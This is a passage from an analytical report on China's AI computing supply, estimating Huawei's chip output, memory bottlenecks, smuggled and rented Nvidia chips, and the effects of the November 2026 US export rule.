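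Most of the capacity that CXMT adds during 2026 won't yield finished chips until 2027, because a wafer takes about five months to become part of one. Epoch AI allows for this lag and assumes that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's figures only in December. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese HBM by three quarters, to about 240,000 chips. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had predicted enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000, using a different chip and a separate forecast of CXMT's production.

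CXMT can probably afford the expansion. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, seven times that of a year earlier. Its chief executive credited new capacity and high prices during a memory shortage, and said that yields had improved. But the shortage also makes ordinary memory more profitable, so CXMT has less commercial reason to switch lines to HBM. It must also supply ByteDance, which has signed a $7 billion agreement, and Tencent, which has a long-term deal, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

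Huawei has found a partial way around the shortage. It sells the 950 in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950DT has HBM that moves 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR's memory moves only 1.6, half as much as the 910C's. Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's specifications, its production date and a purported photograph that this memory is close to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM and which CXMT makes in volume. Huawei markets the 950PR for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic.

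### Packaging and performance per chip

In the last stage, a packaging plant mounts the processor dies and memory on a wired silicon base. A mistake here ruins parts that already worked, so a failure in a larger package wastes more of them. China is relatively strong in packaging. Foreign companies have outsourced this work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and US controls do not explicitly cover much of the equipment. Packaging does not appear to limit Huawei in 2026, but the company's plans for later chips depend heavily on it.

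Huawei intends to double performance with each generation through the Ascend 970. The table below converts its roadmap to H100e, using 16-bit speed for the 910C and 8-bit speed for the rest. Huawei has not published specifications for the 980, so the figure for that chip is based on Epoch AI's assumption that the doubling continues.

| Ascend chip | Expected | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | 0.77 |
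| 950 | 2026 | 0.5 |
| 960 | Late 2027 | 1 |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 2 |
| 980 | 2029 | 4 |

The apparent step backwards in 2026 is partly due to number formats. Unlike the 910C, the 950 has a native 8-bit mode, so it is faster for training in 8-bit arithmetic, at 0.5 H100e versus 0.38 for the 910C. Huawei may also be ahead of its roadmap. China Money Network reports that the company plans to unveil a training version of the 960 in early 2027.

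Denser transistors can provide only a small part of the planned improvement. If SMIC's next process is 20 percent denser and performance rises in proportion to the number of transistors, a 970 with four times the performance of a 950 needs 3.3 times as much silicon, or about 2,700 mm². Huawei would have to fit more or larger dies into each package and limit the failure rate. It would also get only slightly more computing power from each SMIC wafer, because most of the extra performance comes from using more silicon.

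Huawei's answer to this problem is LogicFolding, which stacks one processor die on top of another. Stacking makes defects more likely to ruin a chip, since both dies have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-die stacks would work if each die had a 70 percent yield, but only about 1 percent would if each had a 12 percent yield. Huawei is therefore starting with phone chips, and the first Ascend to use the technique is due in 2030, too late to add much to output before the end of the decade.

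Nvidia is improving its chips faster than Huawei. Its B300 performs 13.5 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, nearly seven times as many as Huawei's 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Nvidia will also make about four times as many chips in 2026, 5.9 million to Huawei's 1.5 million. Multiplying that by the nearly sevenfold gap in performance per chip gives the roughly 25-fold gap in total computing power.

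### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI calculates its figure of 1.5 million chips from the memory available to Huawei. The right-hand column shows each part multiplied by the chip's performance.

| Memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, non-HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
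| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 14 percent of the computing power comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Chips with foreign memory provide over 40 percent, and most of that depends on a stockpile that Huawei cannot legally replace. The 950PR provides the largest share and does not depend on foreign memory, but it is the chip least suited to work that moves a lot of data.

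Forecasts for 2026 have varied widely. The next table converts them to H100e using the same per-chip values. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose estimate Feith cites, counted in units of Nvidia's B300, which equals about 2.5 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100e | Huawei's relative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, without foreign memory | 300,000 | 230,000 | – |
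| Institute for Progress | – | 160,000–400,000 | 1–2% of US output |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 640,000 | 2% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 4% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4% of Nvidia's |

Sales figures now support the higher estimates. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, 86 percent more than a year earlier, according to data from the market research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). These chips equal about 290,000 H100e if all were 950s and 440,000 if all were 910Cs. Huawei therefore probably shipped more in six months than Patel and colleagues expected in a year, and roughly as much as the top of the Institute for Progress range. To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That would be a big increase, but the Wall Street Journal has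 reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million.

Patel and colleagues were close on Chinese HBM but missed two other sources of supply. They expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed half of its 2026 production around it. Their forecast may still be a fair guide to how many chips Huawei can make for the most demanding work.

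In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its computing output as a share of Nvidia's falls from 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The share falls partly because Nvidia's output grows and partly because Huawei replaces the 910C with the less powerful 950. At the values used here, Huawei's output doubles in 2026 but grows only 1.6-fold in 2027, to about 2 million H100e. In the median case, Huawei makes half as many chips each year, and its output is 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2027.

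### Other Chinese designers and foreign factories

Estimates that cover only Huawei leave out many chips. AdValorem cites an IDC total of 2.0 million accelerators for China in the first half of 2026. Subtracting Huawei's 572,000 and Nvidia's 678,000 leaves about 760,000, more than half of them from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon. According to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026), domestic suppliers had passed half of the Chinese market by July. Some of these suppliers are much smaller than Huawei. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and cites reports of about 52,000 from Iluvatar CoreX by mid-2025 and more than 10,000 Biren chips in use.

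These companies together ship more chips than Huawei, but probably much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of domestic AI computing output. If that share holds in 2026, the other companies would add about 220,000 H100e, or about 0.15 H100e per chip if shipments continue at the first-half rate. If their chips were as good as the 950, they would add about 770,000 H100e. Across these two cases, all Chinese designers together would produce between 1.1 and 1.6 million H100e in 2026.

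China Money Network puts the 2026 supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at 3.5 million, about a million of them made overseas. If Huawei accounts for 1.5 million of the total, its competitors get roughly half of their chips from foreign factories.

They could do so legally within limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the rules for contract chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung and created a presumption that any processor made with sufficiently advanced technology was a restricted AI chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption. An approved designer could attest that the chip was slow enough, the chipmaker could package it outside China and verify its transistor count, or an approved packaging company could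 package it and verify the count. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives the limit as 30 billion transistors, with higher limits from 2027 for chips without HBM.

The November 2026 rule, better known for restricting the rental of chips abroad, also narrows these routes. Morrison Foerster explains that its effect depends on where the designer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that one aim is to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, adds that chipmakers can no longer rely on the specifications a customer gives them. Such specifications had proved unreliable in TSMC's dealings with Huawei's intermediaries.

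Samsung and TSMC reacted within days. Both told Chinese customers that they would hold back some chips until the US government granted licences, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times and Reuters. Samsung's customers include Kunlunxin and ByteDance, and TSMC's pause covers restricted orders at 16 nm and below. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips are affected.

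The loss of computing power may be smaller than you would expect from the number of chips. At the density of SMIC's N+3 process, the two processor dies in a 950 would hold about 90 billion transistors. A chip within the 30-billion-transistor limit that used its transistors equally well would therefore provide about 0.17 H100e. A million of them would provide 170,000 H100e, or a tenth to a sixth of all Chinese-designed output in 2026. The loss would be larger if designers had been understating what their chips could do.

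Several designers say they have already moved to domestic suppliers. Biren says it has replaced the affected components and services, and Enflame says it is developing chips with a domestic supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). But Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using Samsung or TSMC when the rule appeared. Investors were doubtful too, and shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX fell to their lowest levels since listing before recovering slightly.

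Chip production that leaves Samsung and TSMC will need capacity at Chinese factories. SMIC has spare capacity for AI chips partly because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo have been able to use TSMC. The new rule also covers some phone processors. An industry source quoted in 박's report expects Washington to approve them but warns of damaging delays. If phone makers turn to SMIC as a precaution, they will compete with Huawei for wafers. Designers whose chips need HBM will also compete with Huawei for CXMT's output.

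### Growth to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Huawei's figure is barely more than its total for 2026, but it would still mean very rapid growth in what China can make for itself. The growth factor depends almost entirely on whether the starting figure includes foreign and slower memory.

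| From | To | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| All Huawei output, 2026 (880,000 H100e) | Output on Chinese HBM, 2028 (1 million) | 1.07 |
| Output on Chinese HBM, 2026 (120,000) | Output on Chinese HBM, 2028 (1 million) | 2.9 |
| All Huawei output, 2026 (880,000) | Optimistic case, 2030 (12–18 million) | 1.9–2.1 |
| Output on Chinese HBM, 2028 (1 million) | Optimistic case, 2030 (12–18 million) | 3.5–4.2 |
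| Nvidia output, 2026 (23 million) | Nvidia output, 2028 (100 million) | 2.1 |

The first row reflects Huawei's stockpile of foreign dies and memory, which let it produce more in 2025 and 2026 than Chinese suppliers could yet support. Its production rose about 1.6-fold between those years, from roughly 560,000 H100e, but that growth is a poor guide to how fast CXMT can expand. As the stockpile runs out, new Chinese memory has to replace it before adding to the total, so output could stall or even fall in 2027 while CXMT's HBM production grows quickly.

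Huawei can reduce the drop. If it kept making 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, each performing like the 950, its 2028 output would be nearly 1.4 million H100e, and growth from 2026 would average about 1.25-fold a year. Its published roadmap through 2029 includes no such plan. Continued smuggling would also help, but probably not enough. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would raise its output to about 11 million H100e, still a ninth of Nvidia's, but it would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

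Including China's other chip designers raises total computing power more than it raises the growth rate, because they draw on the same supply of HBM as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that in 2028 Huawei gets 65 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, or about two-thirds of the Chinese total. If the other designers got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, Chinese HBM would support about 1.5 million H100e across all companies.

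Memory supply will explain much less of Huawei's deficit by 2028. Epoch AI splits the computing power gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's output on Chinese HBM into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power each company gets from a gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 it has only 11 times as much HBM but gets about 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. Huawei does better on total memory bandwidth, which helps more with running models than with training them. Its output on Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's bandwidth to 3.2 percent over the same period.

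In its optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers will process 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has 4 H100e of computing power and 384 GB of memory. To produce 12 to 18 million H100e, Huawei would then have to make 3 to 4.5 million chips, which would need 50 to 75 times as much memory as it gets from Chinese HBM makers in 2026.

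Several of these assumptions are generous. Some forecasts put China's total memory capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month. With everything else unchanged, this would reduce Huawei's output to 8 to 13 million H100e and its annual growth from 2028 onward to about 2.9- to 3.5-fold. If the 980 were also only half as fast as assumed, output would be 4 to 6 million H100e and annual growth 2.0- to 2.5-fold. Huawei's suppliers also have to learn to make better HBM, since Chinese products are two generations behind and the 970 already needs memory between the current standard and the next.

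Processor dies could become scarce again at this scale. If SMIC's dies are 20 percent denser than the 950's, performance rises in proportion, and half of the silicon is usable, making 12 to 18 million H100e a year would take 37,000 to 56,000 wafers a month. That is 50 to 70 percent of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2027. If only a third of the silicon were usable, making 18 million would take 84,000 wafers a month, more than that entire capacity. SMIC and Huawei have three more years to build factories, but they would have to expand and improve yields while Huawei moved to much larger packages.

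Fourfold annual growth after 2028 is therefore possible only if memory, processor dies and packaging all expand on schedule. Even then, much of the output would come late. Memory from wafers started after July 2030 would not be in finished chips until 2031, and a nine-month training run ending in December 2030 would have to begin with the chips Huawei had delivered by March.

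## Chips already in China and chips smuggled in

Huawei's future output will add to the chips that Chinese companies already have. ChinaTalk estimated this existing supply in 2026 by adding up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled, designed at home or rented abroad. Its total is about 2.8 million H100e (2.7 million in a companion article), with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

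| Source | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The AI chips inside China have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s (H100e). Nearly half of the legally bought computing power comes from 1.5 million H20s, and another quarter from 116,000 H800s. Huawei's 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-designed total.

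### Checking the count against demand

Another ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, estimated the same quantity from the work that Chinese AI systems do, before seeing the first total. He calculated that serving chatbots, business customers, recommendation feeds, video generators and surveillance systems takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Assuming that chips doing this work are busy 55 percent of the time, he estimated that China needs about 431,000 H100e.

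For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and added 50 percent for suspected underreporting. Corvino then scaled this up to all Chinese developers, which gave about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, that takes 128,000 H100e, bringing China's total need to at least 558,000. Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has acquired are in use, because many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives about 2.8 million H100e acquired.

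The match between the two totals only weakly supports either one. The last step multiplies the result by five, which assumes that 20 percent of chips are in use, based on conversations and common estimates. At 10 percent, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. Almost any result from the supply count would have fallen within that range.

Corvino's method also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already allows for quiet hours and the months between training runs. On average over a year, about 237,000 H100e serve users and 34,000 train models. Dividing their sum by 0.2 gives only 1.4 million. The demand estimate is better evidence that China has at least half a million H100e than that it has 2.8 million.

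A reader's comment on the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if the speech meant dense 16-bit arithmetic, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China, but only 800,000 if it meant 8-bit arithmetic.

### How a fixed stock loses ground

The table shows how China's stock of 1.8 million H100e would compare with the world's largest training run if China acquired no more chips and could use the whole stock for one run. It assumes that the largest run lasts nine months and that the compute used for the largest run grows fourfold a year from the low starting point of 5×10^26 FLOP.

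| End of year | H100e needed for the largest run | Fixed stock ÷ largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53,000 | 34 |
| 2027 | 210,000 | 8.4 |
| 2028 | 860,000 | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 3.4 million | 0.5 |
| 2030 | 14 million | 0.13 |

The stock of chips is enough to keep pace with frontier training compute until mid-2029, or until early 2028 if frontier compute starts from the high value of 4×10^27 FLOP. A project that could use only half the stock would fall behind six months earlier.

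ChinaTalk's count does not subtract chips that have failed, but failures matter much less than the growth in frontier training compute. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year from the end of 2026, the stock would fall short only about a month sooner. Losses could be higher for smuggled chips because Nvidia would not service them, though ChinaTalk thinks it is still unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

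Old chips also become more expensive to run than new ones. If OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt keeps rising by about a third a year, a chip installed in 2026 will use about three times as much electricity per operation as one installed in 2030. Older chips also need more space and networking equipment to provide the same computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 198,000 A100s before the controls. Together, those chips have about the same arithmetic performance as 25,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

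Companies that can buy B200s have good reason to retire their A100s, but a Chinese company that can't may keep using its A100s for years, as long as the work they do is worth more than the electricity. Old chips will therefore probably stay in use longer in China than in America, but increasingly for serving users and smaller experiments rather than the largest training runs.

### How much has been smuggled

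Smuggling adds newer chips to this stock. Epoch AI's median estimate, published in April 2026, is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This covers only finished chips that physically entered the country, not smuggled memory or chips rented abroad. It combines an estimate based on chips missing from legal supply chains with one based on chips for sale inside China.

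For the first, which it calls diversion, Epoch AI listed allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that: 141,000 H100e in servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and 111,000 bought by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. For example, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers had arrived.

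The correction for undetected cases is much larger. Epoch AI divides the reduced total by the fraction of smuggling it thinks investigators and journalists have found. If 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 60 percent would imply a total of 250,000. A rate of 25 percent would imply 600,000, and 10 percent would imply 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate for chip smuggling is about 25 percent, based partly on how often authorities uncover tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments. The top of its range is 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note, but the total depends far more on the low end. The median estimate of diverted compute is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

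To estimate resales, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024 but had spoken to only some of them. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025. It also assumed that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months when the United States had banned the H20. The Financial Times reported that one seller sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. Epoch AI then added chips that companies obtained without going through these sellers, which it thinks were about 18 percent of the total.

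The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The top of the range is so high because the estimate is the product of two very uncertain numbers, the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells. If both are three times as large as expected, the total is nine times as large.

Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, perhaps too much, because the two estimates share some evidence. Several cases appear in both lists, and some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

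Other estimates differ mainly over which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips in the two years, and ChinaTalk's model gives 378,000. Epoch AI's total in H100e is almost 50 percent higher because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, such as the B200, which has about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic performance. A single case can also change these estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 because of the Supermicro allegations.

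New information about Megaspeed could change these estimates again. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that an Nvidia audit failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If none of those chips went to China, Epoch AI's list would shrink by about 40 percent, but its estimate would fall by less because it already allowed for that possibility. Grunewald also cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That would be more chips than Epoch AI's entire list contains, but nobody has established how many of them are already on it.

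Uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips has a limited effect on China's ability to match the frontier. Adding Epoch AI's low figure to ChinaTalk's counts of legal and Chinese-designed chips gives about 1.7 million H100e inside China, and adding the high figure gives 3.0 million. Because the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, that difference equals about five months of growth.

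### What trade records can show

Customs data provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on cases found by journalists or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers at the same price per H100e as the Supermicro servers, it would equal about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

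*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), found a much larger mismatch for Taiwan. China's records show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's do. Most of this mismatch arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The same difference could explain part of the Malaysian gap, if servers made in Malaysia reached China through another country.

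A mismatch can therefore show that servers reached China indirectly, but not that their export was illegal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues cite prices as evidence that many of the servers shipped were AI servers. The servers that China imported from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, a level they associate only with AI hardware. The average rose sharply in 2026 and exceeded the average for US server imports.

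The estimated value of this trade in 2026 is at least about $11 billion, enough to buy about 620,000 H100e at the Supermicro price. Some of the servers may have been legal, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s have reached mainland China, too few to explain the total. A memory shortage may also have raised the price of ordinary servers, but probably not to $400,000. The prices are therefore fairly strong evidence that AI servers went to China, but weaker evidence of how many.

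In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) state that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. This is SemiAnalysis's broadest claim, and it comes from its own supply model rather than customs records. At the computing power per gigawatt of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100e. It could be as much as 2.1 million if the chips were as efficient as those in the Supermicro case, where Grunewald says the chips would have needed over 100 megawatts.

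Outsiders can't check that model. Nanos and colleagues explain that factories consistently ship more chips than SemiAnalysis can find in data centres outside China. But chips can be missing without having gone to China, for example because they haven't been installed yet. Epoch AI thinks that between 4 and 8 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. A small error in the count of chips awaiting installation could therefore cause a large error in the estimate of how many went to China.

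Trade data are even harder to interpret when the importing country is building its own data centres. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.9 billion in March 2025, over four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware noted that the increase could reflect growth in Malaysia's cloud industry or shipments passing through to China.

Records of individual shipments are specific but cover very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and the Supermicro allegations alone involve nearly 190 times as much money as the shipments it found.

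### How fast smuggling could grow

Smuggled computing power roughly tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. The number of chips grew about 1.7-fold, and the rest of the growth came from smugglers switching to more powerful chips, which raised the average power per chip from about 0.9 to 1.7 H100e. Part of the increase may not recur, since the 2025 ban on the H20 gave Chinese companies a new reason to buy smuggled chips.

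The next table projects the 2025 flow to 2030 under four assumptions, using recent growth rates for computing power per dollar, performance per chip and world sales. The last column starts from the Supermicro case and uses manufacturers' prices, though buyers in China have often paid considerably more.

| What happens to smuggling | Growth factor per year | H100e smuggled in 2030 | Value in 2030 |
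|---|---|---|---|
| Its dollar value stays the same | 1.5 | 3.5 million | $8.5 billion |
| The number of chips stays the same | 1.6 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| Its share of world sales stays the same | 2.5 | 47 million | $110 billion |
| It grows as fast as the frontier | 4 | 490 million | $1.2 trillion |

Because chips keep improving, the computing power smugglers deliver can grow by about half each year even if they move no more chips. But they can't realistically match fourfold annual growth in frontier training compute, which would require their share of the world's output to grow by about 60 percent a year, from less than 4 percent in 2025 to more than a third in 2030.

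Keeping a constant share is less far-fetched, and would bring in more computing power in 2030 than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in its optimistic case. But the trade would have to become 13 times as valuable in five years. Shipments that large would be harder to hide, and governments would have more reason to look for them. Growth of between 1.5- and 2.5-fold a year seems more plausible, and it could be lower if enforcement improves.

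It is unclear whether smuggling is still growing at the 2025 rate. SemiAnalysis's figure implies 1.4 to 2.1 million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's 660,000. If the whole difference arrived in 2026, that year's flow would be about 700,000 to 1.4 million H100e, or 1.5 to 3 times the flow in 2025. But SemiAnalysis may instead believe that more chips arrived in earlier years.

An estimate from the Institute for Progress suggests slower growth in smuggled computing power. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that the institute attributes about 22 percent of China's AI computing power to smuggled chips. That share of the institute's forecast of 4.6 million H100e for the end of 2026 is about 1 million H100e. If 660,000 H100e had arrived by the end of 2025, about 350,000 would arrive in 2026, less than the year before.

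### Enforcement

Seizures have stopped only a tiny share of smuggled chips. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since 2025, and it intercepted 72 servers worth about $13 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October. At the Supermicro price, the two shipments together equal about 1,400 H100e, or 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

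Prosecutions can involve much larger quantities. In October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes charges of smuggling enough servers to provide roughly 17,000 H100e, assuming the same price. An arrest usually comes after the chips have left, so it mainly stops later shipments and discourages other sellers.

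The United States had only eight export control officers overseas in 2025, about one for every billion dollars of smuggled chips. 정 reports that it planned to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2027, if Congress provides the money. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that fines for violations are also rising, but that the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters. Companies that want to comply may get less help recognising a suspicious customer as a result.

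Restricting chips before they reach resellers could have a larger effect than intercepting individual shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many customers headquartered in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the risk that chips would be diverted to China. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Nvidia also expanded its export control programme on 30 November, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

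These measures also affect legitimate customers. Lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, according to banking executives cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). If fewer chips reach Southeast Asia, smugglers will have fewer to divert there, but they could turn to other countries. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of re-exported chips is already the United States, where the new licence requirement for those five countries would make little difference.

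## Chips rented outside China and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in other countries. The owner of the data centre buys the chips and supplies the building, electricity and repairs. The customer sends data and software over the network and downloads the trained model. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that these rentals would give Chinese companies about 1 million H100e by the end of the year. In November, the United States began requiring licences for most of these rentals.

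### Why renting was legal and popular

The Chinese business magazine Caijing (2026) explains that renting chips was legal in most cases because the controls applied to moving them. The main exceptions were that companies on American sanctions or trade blacklists needed permission to rent controlled chips, customers could not use a shell company to hide their identity, and nobody could move the chips to China afterwards.

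Chinese companies rented chips abroad mainly because they could not get enough good ones at home. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts Chinese demand in 2026 at over 5 million AI chips, against a domestic supply of 3.5 million. Data centres in Southeast Asia also had Nvidia's B300, which is scarce in China. Many Chinese companies trained their models abroad and ran them for users on chips at home, since less powerful hardware was enough for running them.

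Data centre operators expanded quickly to meet demand from Chinese and other customers. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures cited by Caijing.

American officials paid more attention to chips rented abroad after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models on several tests. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training it on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. By August, the Bureau of Industry and Security was reviewing how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

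### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

정 reports that the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027 if the trends before the rule continued. It expected China's total AI computing power to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same year. Rented capacity would grow 2.8-fold, and the rest of China's computing power only about 1.7-fold. Rentals would supply over 40 percent of the year's increase, but they would still grow more slowly than frontier training compute that quadruples each year.

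ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2026 is almost the same, but its range of 600,000 to 1.8 million is a better guide to the uncertainty than the similarity of the two estimates. Customs records don't show who uses a chip. Nvidia's accounts are also of limited use, because the company bills about 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore but over 99 percent of that equipment goes elsewhere.

Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American cloud company Oracle, China Money Network reports, and ByteDance and Alibaba have sought similar deals. If all of Tencent's chips were B300s, at about 2.5 H100e each, the contract would provide 250,000 H100e, a quarter of the Institute for Progress estimate. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in roughly two months. Older chips would take longer, and the leased chips may not all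 be running.

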